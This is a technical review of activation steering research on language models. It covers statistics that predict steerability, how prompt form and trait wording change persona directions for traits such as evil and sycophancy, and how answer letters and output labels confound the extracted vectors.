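Some behaviours steer well whatever form the prompts take, and two simple statistics help predict which ones. Both need only the activations already used to extract the direction, so they take almost no extra computation.

Directional agreement is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the final direction. In the noise model above, it is about $1/\sqrt{1 + s/m}$, which gives 0.5 when $s/m$ is 3 and 0.25 when it is 15. It is therefore another measure of the consistent difference relative to the scatter.

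The discriminability index $d'$ measures how well the two sets separate along the direction. With $\bar\kappa$ for the average projection of a set and $\sigma^2$ for its variance,

$$d' = \frac{|\bar\kappa_+ - \bar\kappa_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2\right)}}$$

On Braun's scale the averages lie at 1 and −1, so the numerator is always 2. If both sets are bell-shaped and equally spread out, a random trait-side activation scores above a random opposite-side one 76% of the time when $d'$ is 1 and 98% of the time when $d'$ is 3.

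Across the 36 behaviours, higher values of either statistic went with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this analysis to six models from three families and 38 multiple-choice datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the direction divided by the total variance within the two sets, which is close to $m/s$. Its correlation with steering ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models. Directional agreement predicted steering nearly as well, and both measures remained predictive when the researchers controlled for the dataset or the layer.

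Bhattarai and Alhanai also tried to find out why the signal-to-noise ratio works. They built artificial activations from a known feature direction plus a random handful of other features, and computed a difference of means. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the result matched the true direction. This correlation depends on how they built the data, so it does not guarantee that a high ratio means a correct direction in real prompts. The other features varied in the same way on both sides of the contrast, so they would cancel with enough data, and only sampling noise could make the result inaccurate. In real prompts, an unintended difference such as reply length can recur in every pair, and it then raises the ratio instead of averaging out.

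A smaller problem is that separation can be overstated when it's measured on the same pairs used to find the direction. Braun also fitted classifiers to the activations, and these separated the two sets with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that steered badly. But there were only 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, and a linear classifier can almost always split that few points perfectly, even with random labels. A difference of means has less freedom to fit the sample, but it's still safer to compute $d'$ on pairs that weren't used to find the direction.

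Hundia and colleagues used $d'$ to choose a layer for steering. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer, and trying the top three layers achieved 97%. For free responses, with directions averaged over the response tokens, these figures were 89% and 100%. Robertson and colleagues narrowed the choice of layers using the agreement among differences at the last token of the prompt. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the number of trials needed to get close to the best result by about 40%.

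Hundia and colleagues also checked whether the sign of an individual response's projection correctly indicated if the response showed the behaviour. In multiple choice, the sign was almost always correct for the three behaviours whose highest $d'$ was between about 5 and 10, but its accuracy was close to chance for survival instinct and sycophancy, whose highest $d'$ was about 2. For free responses, the results varied widely between behaviours, models and ways of computing the direction, so a direction that passes every check in multiple choice can still measure a behaviour poorly in ordinary text.

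The cosine between two directions is a less consistent guide to steering. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared directions meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. When the directions came from different cues in the prompts, they aligned only in the model where steering changed behaviour. But in Qwen-3.5 9B, directions from different sets of questions had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, and steering had no effect on behaviour. Conversely, a direction from one set of questions aligned with none of the others but still transferred to a different set. That direction came from layer 3, however, and cosines between vectors from different layers are hard to interpret.

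### Evil as a description, a dialogue and a story

In the paper that followed persona vectors through pretraining, Moskvoretskii and colleagues also made a more drastic change of form. They used base models, which have learned only to continue text and don't reliably follow system prompts, so the text itself had to establish an evil or a harmless character. They did this in three ways:

- **Description:** a paragraph describes a man called Alex, and the model continues a sentence about what Alex would do in some situation.
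- **Dialogue:** the model reads short conversations in which Alex gives malicious or decent advice, and then writes Alex's next line.
- **Narration:** the model reads example stories and continues a new one from a neutral opening.

The cosines between the three evil directions were all below 0.5 in both OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data.

Changing the judge model made much less difference than changing the form of the prompts. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced GPT-4.1-mini, directions from the same form had cosines of 0.93 to 0.99 with their earlier versions. Directions from different forms, compared across the two judges, had cosines of only 0.43 to 0.48. This is reassuring about the filter, but the judge only affects which responses are included in the average, not the instructions in the prompts.

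Noise is a bigger worry here than in Braun's experiment. The share of generated pairs that passed the filter was 72% for description, 28% for narration and 14% for dialogue. If each form started from 100 pairs, as in the paper's standard procedure, the dialogue direction was computed from only about 14. If $s/m$ is 2.5, correcting for noise raises the cosine between dialogue and narration only from 0.43 to 0.49. If $s/m$ is 15, the cosine would rise to 0.77, and most of the apparent effect of form would be noise. The two judges' dialogue directions have a cosine of 0.93, which suggests less noise than an $s/m$ of 15 would produce, unless both judges scored the same responses. Comparing directions from two separate halves of the dialogue responses would show how noisy the dialogue direction is.

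Each direction made the model more evil on the other forms' tests as well as its own. The table gives the rise in OLMo-3-7B's evil score, which is on a scale from 0 to 100. The unsteered model scored between 1 and 2.

| Direction from | Description tests | Dialogue tests | Narration tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |
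| All three pooled | 9.0 | 20.1 | 8.3 |

Every effect was statistically significant except that of the dialogue direction on the narration tests. The form of the test mattered more than the form of the extraction prompts, and the dialogue direction wasn't the best one even on dialogues. In Apertus-8B, by contrast, each of the three directions did best on its own kind of test. On that model's narration tests, steering with the narration direction gave a score of 21.3, compared with 5.3 for the dialogue direction.

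The directions also affected coherence differently. In OLMo-3-7B, text steered with the description direction averaged a coherence score of 56 out of 100, against about 71 for each of the other two. The ranking of the directions depended on the judge. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the dialogue direction scored 47.8 on the dialogue tests, against about 33 for description and narration.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then classified the kinds of evil each direction produced, using four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, attacks driven by threatened pride, harm in the service of an ideal, and cruelty for pleasure. In OLMo-3-7B, harm as a means to an end was the most common kind with every direction. The description direction produced more attacks driven by threatened pride, while the dialogue direction produced more harm in the service of an ideal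 and very little cruelty for pleasure.

This fits the idea that each form picks out a different facet of the trait, but the evidence for particular facets is weak. In Apertus-8B, the dialogue direction produced more cruelty for pleasure as well as more wounded pride, so the link between form and facet didn't hold in the second model. GPT-4.1 assigned the categories, and the check against human labels included only two cases of wounded pride and six of cruelty for pleasure.

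The three sets of prompts differed in more than form. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the prompts for the descriptions. GPT-5.1 helped draft the dialogues, which the researchers then edited. The stories came from a Llama 3 model with its refusals removed, because leading models refused to write them, and it was instructed to use a plain, matter-of-fact tone. The characters are quite different. In one description, Alex plots other people's suffering like a chess player, while in one dialogue he advises someone to keep an anxious colleague anxious. Even if the form were the same, different characters could lead to directions that capture different facets of the trait and have lower cosines with each other.

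### What three directions can share

Suppose three directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.45 with one another, roughly as in this study. The simplest explanation is that each is the sum of a shared part and a unique part, with the unique parts perpendicular to one another and to the shared part. The shared part then has a squared length of 0.45, so its cosine with each direction is $\sqrt{0.45} \approx 0.67$.

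Averaging the three keeps the common part whole and cuts the squared length of the private remainder from 0.55 to a third of that. The cosine between the average and the common part is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45}{0.45 + 0.55/3}} \approx 0.84$$

With ten such forms it would be 0.94. Pooling the forms should therefore bring the direction closer to the trait, as long as the trait is all they have in common.

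The three cosines could also arise without a part common to all three directions, because each pair could share something that the third lacks. For example, descriptions and stories can both include an evil character's thoughts, which a line of dialogue does less easily. If each pair shares a separate component with a squared length of 0.45 in each direction, all three cosines are still 0.45. A fourth form would help. If its direction also had a cosine of 0.45 with each of the others, sharing only in pairs would need a squared length of $3 \times 0.45 = 1.35$ within each direction, which exceeds the total of 1. At least three of the directions would then have to share something.

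The part these directions share isn't necessarily the trait either. All three forms contrast a harmful character with a helpful one, so the shared part could include general negativity or a hostile tone. Cosines between the evil direction and the directions for other unpleasant traits, such as rudeness, would help show how much of the 0.45 is specific to evil.

The pooled direction in the table wasn't clearly better than the others. It did best on the narration tests, but description did better on the other two. This is weaker evidence against a common part than it may seem. The researchers pooled the responses that passed the filter, so description probably supplied about 63% of them. If the three differences were similar in length, that imbalance lowers the pooled direction's cosine with the common part from 0.84 to 0.80. At a fixed steering strength, the pooled direction would then push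 the model about 1.2 times as far along the common part as a single form's direction does. For effects of the size in the table, that would add between one and five points. Scores for individual answers had standard deviations of roughly 18 to 35 points, so most gains of that size would be hard to detect with 200 answers per test. The parts specific to each form may also contain real facets of evil, in which case pooling dilutes some of what made each direction work.

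## Changing the trait description and the writer of the prompts

A researcher can keep using opposed system prompts and change only their words. There are four ways to do this, and a low cosine between the old and new directions means something different in each case.

- **Paraphrasing:** "Be cruel to the user" becomes "Treat the user with cruelty." The request is the same, so a low cosine would mean that the method is picking up the wording.
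- **Redefining the trait:** "Evil" now means harming people for gain, where it used to mean enjoying their pain. The direction should change if the model represents these facets separately.
- **Choosing another opposite:** The evil prompts stay as they are, but neutral prompts replace the kind ones. Some change is to be expected, because the subtraction now removes something else.
- **Changing the writer:** Another language model writes the prompts from the same description. It will choose new phrases, and it may also understand the trait differently or pick another opposite.

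### Paraphrases

The simplest experiment would be to paraphrase the instructions, compute a new direction and report its cosine similarity with the old one. Nobody seems to have published this for a character trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could have made the comparison, since they used five phrasings of each instruction, but they pooled the responses.

We can estimate the answer from the variance shares that Robertson and colleagues found: 16% for the instruction pair, 42% for the question and 42% for the combination of the two. Suppose two directions each come from $k$ instruction pairs of their own but use the same 100 questions. The error due to the questions is then common to both directions, so

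$$\cos \approx \frac{m + 0.42\,s/100}{m + 0.16\,s/k + 0.42\,s/100 + 0.42\,s/(100k)}$$

| Instruction pairs per direction | $s/m = 1$ | $s/m = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Braun's directions from instructions had an $s/m$ of about 1 or less. Replacing all five pairs with new ones from the same writer would therefore probably give a direction with a cosine above 0.9 to the original, while a direction from a single pair would depend noticeably on that pair's wording. Directions from strict paraphrases might agree more closely, because the pipeline's instruction pairs are meant to cover different aspects of a trait.

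*PERSONA* comes close to a rewording experiment because it computes separate directions for the two ends of each Big Five dimension. For "consistent", the low end of openness, one pair of instructions contrasts traditional and established methods with innovative and novel ones. The prompts for "inventive", the high end, presumably make much the same contrast in reverse. If so, the two directions for each dimension measure one contrast in two wordings, and their cosine should be near −1. The cosine of −0.843 between "outgoing" and "solitary" comes from this paper. Ignoring the sign, that is a little lower than the estimate for five pairs, but the two ends also had different descriptions and separate sets of questions.

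Changing the questions can change a direction even when the rest of the prompt stays the same. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, directions extracted with the same cue but different question sets had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.91 in one comparison, and much lower ones in Qwen-3.5 9B. Tests of paraphrases are therefore easier to interpret when the questions stay fixed.

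A single word in the trait description can also determine whether a direction can be extracted at all, as Zeng and colleagues found with "evil" in gpt-oss-20b. Describing the same conduct without that word might have produced usable responses, and would be worth trying before concluding that a trait can't be extracted.

### What the definitions cover

Papers often use the same trait word for different things. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define sycophancy as agreeing with the user whether or not the user is correct, which fits factual questions best. The CAA questions also cover matters of opinion and identity, such as the one about Sikh teachings, that have no single correct answer. Wu and Henriksson contrast "sycophantic" with "candid", which extends sycophancy to undeserved praise. A model that corrects every factual error but praises every bad essay would look honest under Moskvoretskii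 and colleagues' definition and sycophantic under Wu and Henriksson's contrast.

The examples can also fail to match the definition. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe an evil character as one who harms or manipulates people through deception and cruelty, but in their sample reply to the lost-wallet question, the character only keeps the cash and blames the neighbour for not being more careful.

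The differences are easier to see for the trait of concern for others, because three papers give their wording in full. One is *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025), a questionnaire study.

| Paper | Trait | Wording | Facets it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Zhang | Altruism | Helping others, often at a cost, with nothing expected back | Sacrifice |
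| *PERSONA* | Compassionate | Cooperative, empathetic and trusting; puts harmony and others' needs first | Warmth, trust, avoiding conflict |
| Frising and Balcells | Agreeableness | Questionnaire items such as "I feel little concern for others" | How a character describes itself |

A reply that tells a friend their business plan will fail, at some risk to the friendship, could count as altruism for Sun and Zhang. In *PERSONA*, the same reply leans towards "self-interested", the opposite of "compassionate", because the definition of "self-interested" begins "Competitive, skeptical, and direct" and includes critical evaluation and straightforward communication. A direction built from this contrast may therefore partly capture bluntness. In the questionnaire study, the model played Tony Soprano, a television mob boss, and disagreed that he feels little concern for others, citing his loyalty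 to his family.

Sun and Zhang's wording may also help explain why steering with the forgiveness direction raised the judge's ratings but made the model's choices less forgiving in several games. Their descriptions of altruism and forgiveness both begin "Responses that emphasize", which describes a way of talking more than a way of acting. In a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only small amounts, around 30 dollars. The word "emphasize" can't be the whole explanation, though, because the altruism direction came from similar wording and raised the average gift in a game of dividing 100 dollars from 15 dollars to as much as 55.

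They also changed the prompts to be about others' traits, and computed directions for expecting *others* to be altruistic or forgiving. These directions changed the model's predictions about other players more than the original ones did, so the two kinds of direction are at least partly distinct. Similarly, *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* replaces a single empathy direction with three, for emotional reaction, interpretation and exploration. If the trait description just says "empathetic", the mix of the three depends on the writer of the prompts.

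These results don't include the cosine between, for example, Sun and Zhang's altruism direction and *PERSONA*'s compassion direction. It would be easy to compute, since both papers used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and layer 20.

### Another opposite

Let $e$, $k$ and $n$ be the average activations under evil, kind and neutral prompts. We want to compare the directions $e - k$ and $e - n$. They share the evil average, so they will agree somewhat even if the kind and neutral averages are unrelated. If the three averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the angle between the two directions is 60 degrees. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore a better baseline than zero.

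A cosine near 1 is also ambiguous. Neutral may lie between evil and kind on a single line, as a simple scale would require, or the model may already be kind by default, so that the neutral and kind averages nearly coincide. A researcher can distinguish these cases by checking where the neutral average falls along the line from evil to kind and how far it lies from that line.

Sun and Zhang's steering results also suggest that altruism and selfishness don't form a simple scale. Moderate steering against altruism made the model slightly more selfish, but at coefficients below −2 it began to offer more money in two of the games. Very strong steering also damages the text, so this doesn't prove that selfishness has its own direction. Contrasting selfish with neutral prompts would test that more directly.

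### Another writer

*PERSONA* tested the effect of changing which language model writes the opposed system prompts. Four models wrote prompts for the Big Five traits, and the researchers used each set to compute directions for steering the same model, LLaMA-3-8B. They then scored the steered model on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions per trait.

| Writer of the prompts | PersonalityBench score |
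|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct | 8.93 |

A judge model rates each response from 1 to 5 for the intended end of the trait. The score adds the ratings for the two ends, so it runs from 2 to 10. The average rating per end fell from 4.80 when the strongest model wrote the prompts to 4.47 when the weakest did. The weakest writer's directions still did better than prompting the model with a single adjective for the trait, which scored 8.39, or about 4.2 per end. So you don't need a frontier model to write prompts that give a usable steering vector.

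If we treat the questions as independent, the variance that the paper reports implies that the sampling error of a score should be about 0.04, far smaller than the drop of 0.67. But there is only one score per writer, so some of the gaps between writers could be due to variation between drafts by the same writer. Having one writer produce two sets of prompts would show how large that variation is.

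The ablation compares the effects of the directions, not the directions themselves. For small amounts of steering, the change in the judge's score is roughly

$$\Delta \approx \alpha\, v \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Anything in $v$ perpendicular to $g$ has no effect on this score. Take two directions of length 1 that each have a cosine of 0.5 with $g$. They raise the score equally, yet their cosine with each other can be anything from −0.5 to 1. So similar scores from different writers can't show that their directions agree.

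A lower score also doesn't show that the directions differ. If a small model writes mild instructions, the activations on the two sides will be closer together and the difference of means will be shorter. A shorter vector has less effect when added with the same coefficient, even if it points in exactly the same direction. Reporting the cosines between the four directions for each trait would have taken almost no extra work, since the directions already existed.

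### Directions from questionnaires

Researchers can also take the wording from a psychological questionnaire. Its items are fixed and public, so two people can at least start from the same text.

Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B play 406 fictional characters and answer a standard 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of them, with a short explanation for every answer. The answers gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations became its description. They then put each description in the system prompt and asked ten ordinary questions, from describing a difficult decision to naming the primary colors. Finally, they averaged the activations of characters with the same score on a trait and fitted a linear regression:

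$$s_i = w^\top a_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $s_i$ is a trait score, $a_i$ is the average activation for that score, and the weight vector $w$ is the trait direction.

Directions for different traits overlapped little, and directions for the same trait from different token positions agreed reasonably well. The directions also separated adjectives that psychologists associate with the high end of each trait from those they associate with the low end, even though the researchers hadn't used these adjectives in the fitting. Steering was less successful. It changed which statements about itself the model picked from a list but had limited influence on open-ended text.

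I would be careful about reading much into the low overlap. With ten items per trait, each scored from 1 to 5, there are only 41 possible totals, so the regression has at most 41 averaged points for each question. Each Llama 3.3 70B activation has 8,192 numbers, so infinitely many weight vectors can fit those points perfectly, and the regression returns only one of them. Regression also weights the dimensions differently from a difference of means, so the two methods can give different directions from the same activations. Because so few points can be fit perfectly in many ways, the success on new adjectives is better evidence than the fit.

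Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, kept the difference of means. A Llama model used human-rated personality tags to write self-descriptions for over 2,100 fictional characters. Each of three smaller models then played the characters and completed a questionnaire on eight "functions" from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as extroverted feeling. For each function, the researchers asked the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters five open questions and took the difference between the two groups' average response activations. Steering with this difference could move the questionnaire score by up to 53 points out of 100, mostly by lowering it. No score rose more than 10.8 points above its unsteered level.

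In both studies a language model still writes the character descriptions and chooses the answers, so the questionnaire fixes the wording of the items but not of the prompts that produce the activations. The questionnaire can also add a confound if the same characters score high on many functions. Zai and colleagues report that Aladdin scored high on most of the eight. If several characters do, they will be in the high group for most functions, and the resulting directions will share whatever those characters have in common.

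*PERSONA* reports a PersonalityBench score of 6.93 for another questionnaire-based method and 9.60 for its own. However, the lower-scoring method works on selected attention heads, so the gap may have little to do with the questionnaire. Comparing a questionnaire direction with a persona-vector direction for the same trait, in the same model and at the same layer, would be much more informative, but none of these papers makes that comparison.

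### Choosing the whole list of traits

Researchers who want several directions also have to choose which traits to include. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a paper from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, compared three trait frameworks across three model families. Two came from psychology, the Big Five (OCEAN) and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), and the third was an ad hoc collection. The effective rank was 97 to 99% for OCEAN and MBTI and 85% for the ad hoc collection. The paper concludes that independence depends mainly on the framework's design, not on the model.

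Effective rank measures how many separate dimensions a set of vectors fills. A common version starts from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix whose rows are the vectors, which measure how far the set extends along each of its main axes. It turns them into shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

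Five perpendicular vectors of equal length give 5, or 100% of the maximum. Five identical ones give 1, or 20%.

The percentage can be high even when the directions overlap considerably. By this formula, five directions with a cosine of 0.3 between every pair still have an effective rank of 97%. (A stricter version uses squared singular values, and there 97% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.13.) The percentage also depends on the number of traits. With 20 traits, the same cosine of 0.3 gives 94%. Adding an exact synonym to five perpendicular traits lowers the figure from 100% to 82%. Noise raises the effective rank, because badly measured directions are closer to perpendicular.

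The paper is right that a list with near-synonyms will give overlapping directions in any model that understands the words. But if a good framework were enough to prevent overlap, the Big Five should give nearly perpendicular directions however researchers extract them. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) used texts labelled high or low on each trait and found substantial overlap between Big Five directions in Llama and Mistral models. *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, which has the same first author, describes the extraction method, which takes the last-token activations from 5,000 texts per side and combines the difference of means across layers.

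| Study | Texts behind the Big Five directions | Overlap between traits |
|---|---|---|
| *Persona Non Grata* | Matched pairs of sentences | Mean cosine of 0.08 to 0.09 in two models |
| Frising and Balcells | Characters with questionnaire scores | Low |
| *PERSONA* | Opposed system prompts | Up to 0.75 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Texts labelled high or low | Substantial |

The mean cosines in *Persona Non Grata* may be small because larger positive and negative values cancel. *PERSONA* describes its directions as approximately orthogonal, but its appendix lists cosines of 0.751 for "calm" and "dependable", −0.714 for "calm" and "careless", and 0.635 for "outgoing" and "careless". The traits in each pair come from different Big Five dimensions, but their directions are still far from orthogonal. *PERSONA* attributes this to stereotypes the model learned from its training text, such as the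 idea that calm people are reliable.

The evidence on the model's role is mixed. In *Persona Non Grata*, the pattern of cosines between traits was very similar across four models, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.99. This supports the workshop paper's view that the model matters little. But different models learn from much the same text, so they may all have learned the same relations between traits. We can't tell from this agreement whether the pattern comes from the researcher's prompts or from the shared training text.

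Zai and colleagues found a larger difference between models. They tested how much of a direction for two functions combined lies in the plane of two *unrelated* functions. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the part outside the plane had an average length of 0.77, where the whole direction has length 1, so roughly 40% of the squared length was inside. For Gemma-3-4B, the average was 0.38, so about 86% was inside. Almost none of a random direction would lie in the plane. MBTI grew out of the same Jungian theory, yet these directions were far from independent. The characters who score high on everything may explain part of this.

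The workshop paper also made the directions perpendicular with the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which takes the vectors in turn and removes from each its components along the earlier ones. The model's behaviour hardly changed. This isn't surprising for OCEAN and MBTI, because there was little to remove. Even in our example of five directions with cosines of 0.3, the last vector still has a cosine of 0.90 with the original. The result is more informative for the ad hoc list, where the procedure should have changed some vectors considerably.

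Bhandari and colleagues tried something similar on their overlapping directions. They steered towards and away from each trait and had a judge rate the text on all five traits from 1 to 5. In Llama-3-8B, the largest unintended change averaged 3.1 points across the five directions, as much as the intended change. Steering for openness changed neuroticism more than openness. With perpendicular directions, the 3.1-point average fell only to 2.9, and the text became less fluent.

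The formula for steering effects suggests why. Each trait has its own $g$, and making two steering vectors perpendicular to each other doesn't make either one perpendicular to the other trait's $g$. The judge may also be unable to score the traits separately. If steering for openness makes the model sound cheerful, a judge could reasonably score it as both more open and less neurotic based on the same sentences.

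## Finding unintended differences between the two sets of prompts

A difference of means cancels only what is equal on both sides. To see how much besides the trait can remain, treat an activation as a sum of features. If $f_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ in text $x$ and $u_j$ is that feature's direction, then

$$a(x) = a_0 + \sum_j f_j(x)\,u_j, \qquad v = \sum_j \big(\bar f_j^{+} - \bar f_j^{-}\big)\,u_j$$

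where the bars are averages over the trait side and the opposite side. A feature can matter even if it appears in a minority of the texts. Suppose 30% of the replies on one side are refusals, against 10% on the other. A fifth of the refusal direction then enters $v$. If the refusal direction is five times as long as the difference due to the trait, refusal contributes as much to $v$ as the trait does.

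The main confounds to look for are answer letters, the topic or task, the length and tone of the text, words that name the trait, refusals, and role-playing by the model. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these, but the evidence for the others comes only from reading the prompts.

### Pairs that change more than the trait

Some confounds are visible from reading the prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can't determine a unique steering direction. They computed directions from 50 pairs of prompts per trait and published an example pair for each trait. The table paraphrases these examples, and its last column is based on reading them, not on measurement.

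| Trait | Trait side | Opposite side | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | A professional email on the quarter's results | A text message telling a friend about the quarter | Medium, audience, probably length |
| Truthfulness | An accurate summary of an event | Invented but believable details about it | Task: summarizing or inventing |
| Agreeableness | A warm, supportive reply to a coworker's proposal | Sharp opposition to the proposal | Verdict on the proposal |
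| Politeness | A diplomatic answer to a coworker's criticism | A blunt answer to a critic, who may not be a coworker | Possibly the relationship |
| Sentiment | A glowing review of a favourite product | A critical review of a disappointing one | Little |

The formality pair would be easy to improve by asking for a formal and a casual email to the same colleagues. The truthfulness pair has a deeper problem, because a model that invents details on request isn't lying to anyone. The direction extracted from this pair may separate fiction from reporting and have little to do with honesty.

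The prompts that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used for base models are better matched. Both sides describe a character called Alex and use the same questions, which removes most differences in topic and in whether the model plays a role. But the descriptions still differ in more than the intended trait. The impolite Alex has no patience for pleasantries and says exactly what he thinks, while the polite one is warm and always takes the time to make people feel heard. These descriptions also differ in candour, and they would probably have affected the length of the continuations if the researchers hadn't capped them at 64 tokens. The serious Alex, the opposite of the humorous one, believes that communication is for transmitting information accurately and efficiently, so the humour direction could include some carelessness about facts.

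### Reassigning the answer letters

Multiple-choice prompts allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can change the answer letters without changing the question. Tan and colleagues had already documented steering vectors that depend on spurious features of their datasets. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the effect of the letters from the effect of the answers' meaning.

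The researchers used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. The extraction prompts always listed taboo as answer A, normal as B and expected as C. The researchers recorded the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, and averaged the differences between contexts with different labels. The direction from taboo to expected was therefore also a direction from answer A to answer C.

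They then kept the direction, layer and steering strength fixed and changed which letter stood for which label. If A now means expected, B taboo and C normal, a direction for the meaning should raise A relative to B, while a direction for the letters should still raise C relative to A. The table gives both effects, averaged over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three pairs of labels. Each number is the change in the gap between two answers' log-likelihoods, minus the change that random vectors of the same length produced.

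| Meaning of A / B / C at test | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (as in extraction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The letter effect and the meaning effect are equal under the original assignment, so the usual test can't distinguish them. After reassignment, the letter effect stays large, while the meaning effect falls and sometimes reverses.

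We can estimate how much meaning and letters each contribute by assuming that their effects add. Each label has each letter equally often across the six assignments, so the letters cancel in the average meaning effect and the meanings cancel in the average letter effect. The average effects of 1.01 for meaning and 3.60 for letters sum to 4.61, close to the 4.63 measured under the original assignment, so the assumption seems reasonable. By this estimate, letters account for about 78% of what looked like successful steering.

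In a larger test, Gao and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options and replaced A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. The vector still tended to favour the identifier in the same alphabetical or numerical place, such as Z where it had favoured C, though less strongly. In every model, an option's row on the page had less effect than its identifier. The identifier also had more effect than the option's meaning in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but in Qwen the meaning had more effect (2.20 against 1.55), a difference the averages don't show.

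To locate the letter effect within the vector, the researchers computed which small changes to an activation most raise one letter's score relative to another's. These changes lay mostly in a subspace of 4 to 16 dimensions. The part of the steering vector inside that subspace had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its letter effect. The rest of the vector kept only 1.0% of the effect, despite having 84.6% of the squared length.

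The cosine between two directions can therefore be a poor guide to how similar their letter effects are. Suppose two directions of length 1 share only the 15.4% part and are otherwise perpendicular. They would have nearly the same letter effect but a cosine of only 0.15. If they shared everything except that part, their cosine would be 0.85, but their letter effects could be completely different.

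With Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the meaning effect was larger than the letter effect under all five reassignments. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 on a probability scale, against −0.02 to 0.10 for the letter effect. The difference from NormBank may be due to steering depth rather than the dataset. For NormBank, the researchers steered about three quarters of the way through each model, but for Social Chemistry they steered about halfway through Llama, Mistral and Gemma. When they varied the depth on NormBank and kept the vector lengths equal, the letter effect minus the meaning effect was −0.06 at half depth and 0.24 at three quarters. Running Social Chemistry at the later layers would show whether depth explains the difference.

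NormBank is also a worst case, because each label was always paired with the same letter during extraction. This is $p = 1$ in the earlier CAA notation, so none of the letter contribution cancels. Gao and colleagues also tested published CAA directions for hallucination and refusal in two Llama 2 models. Swapping the letters at test time left the effect at 0.94 to 1.10 times its original size, which suggests that the letter contributions had largely cancelled in those directions.

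A direction that still works when the answer letters are swapped may not affect ordinary text. The same Llama 2 models answered open-ended questions, and three judge models scored 918 responses from 0 to 10. The steering multiplier was 1 for multiple-choice questions and 2 for open-ended ones, so only the pattern of results is comparable between the two.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice (log-likelihood gap) | Open-ended (judge score) |
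|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +3.3 | +1.60 |
| Refusal | +3.3 | −0.13 |
| Sycophancy | −0.48 | +1.11 |

The refusal direction strongly favoured the refusing option in multiple choice but didn't make the models refuse more in conversation. One judge recorded an average change of exactly zero, possibly because the responses were already at one end of the scale. The sycophancy direction worked in conversation but not in multiple choice, so a researcher who tested only multiple choice would have discarded it.

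### When success always comes with the same label

A similar problem arises when the two sets are a model's successes and failures. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a logic task in which a model must say whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct almost always answered "entailment" (the statement follows), even when asked whether "Alice is married to Bob" implies that Alice is married to Alice.

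Yuan and Vlachos computed a vector by subtracting average activations on failures from those on successes, which should capture whatever the model does when it reasons correctly. But when the correct answer is "contradiction", every success ends in that word and every failure ends in "entailment", so the difference between success and failure is also a difference between two output words. They call this the label-outcome confound.

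When they added the vector only to questions whose right answer was "contradiction", accuracy rose to 100%. Adding it to questions whose right answer was "entailment" cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, with the model wrongly answering "contradiction" on 298 of 500. Adding the vector only at the final label produced the full gain on contradictions, while adding it only during the written reasoning produced no gain. So the vector seems to have changed the final label without improving the reasoning.

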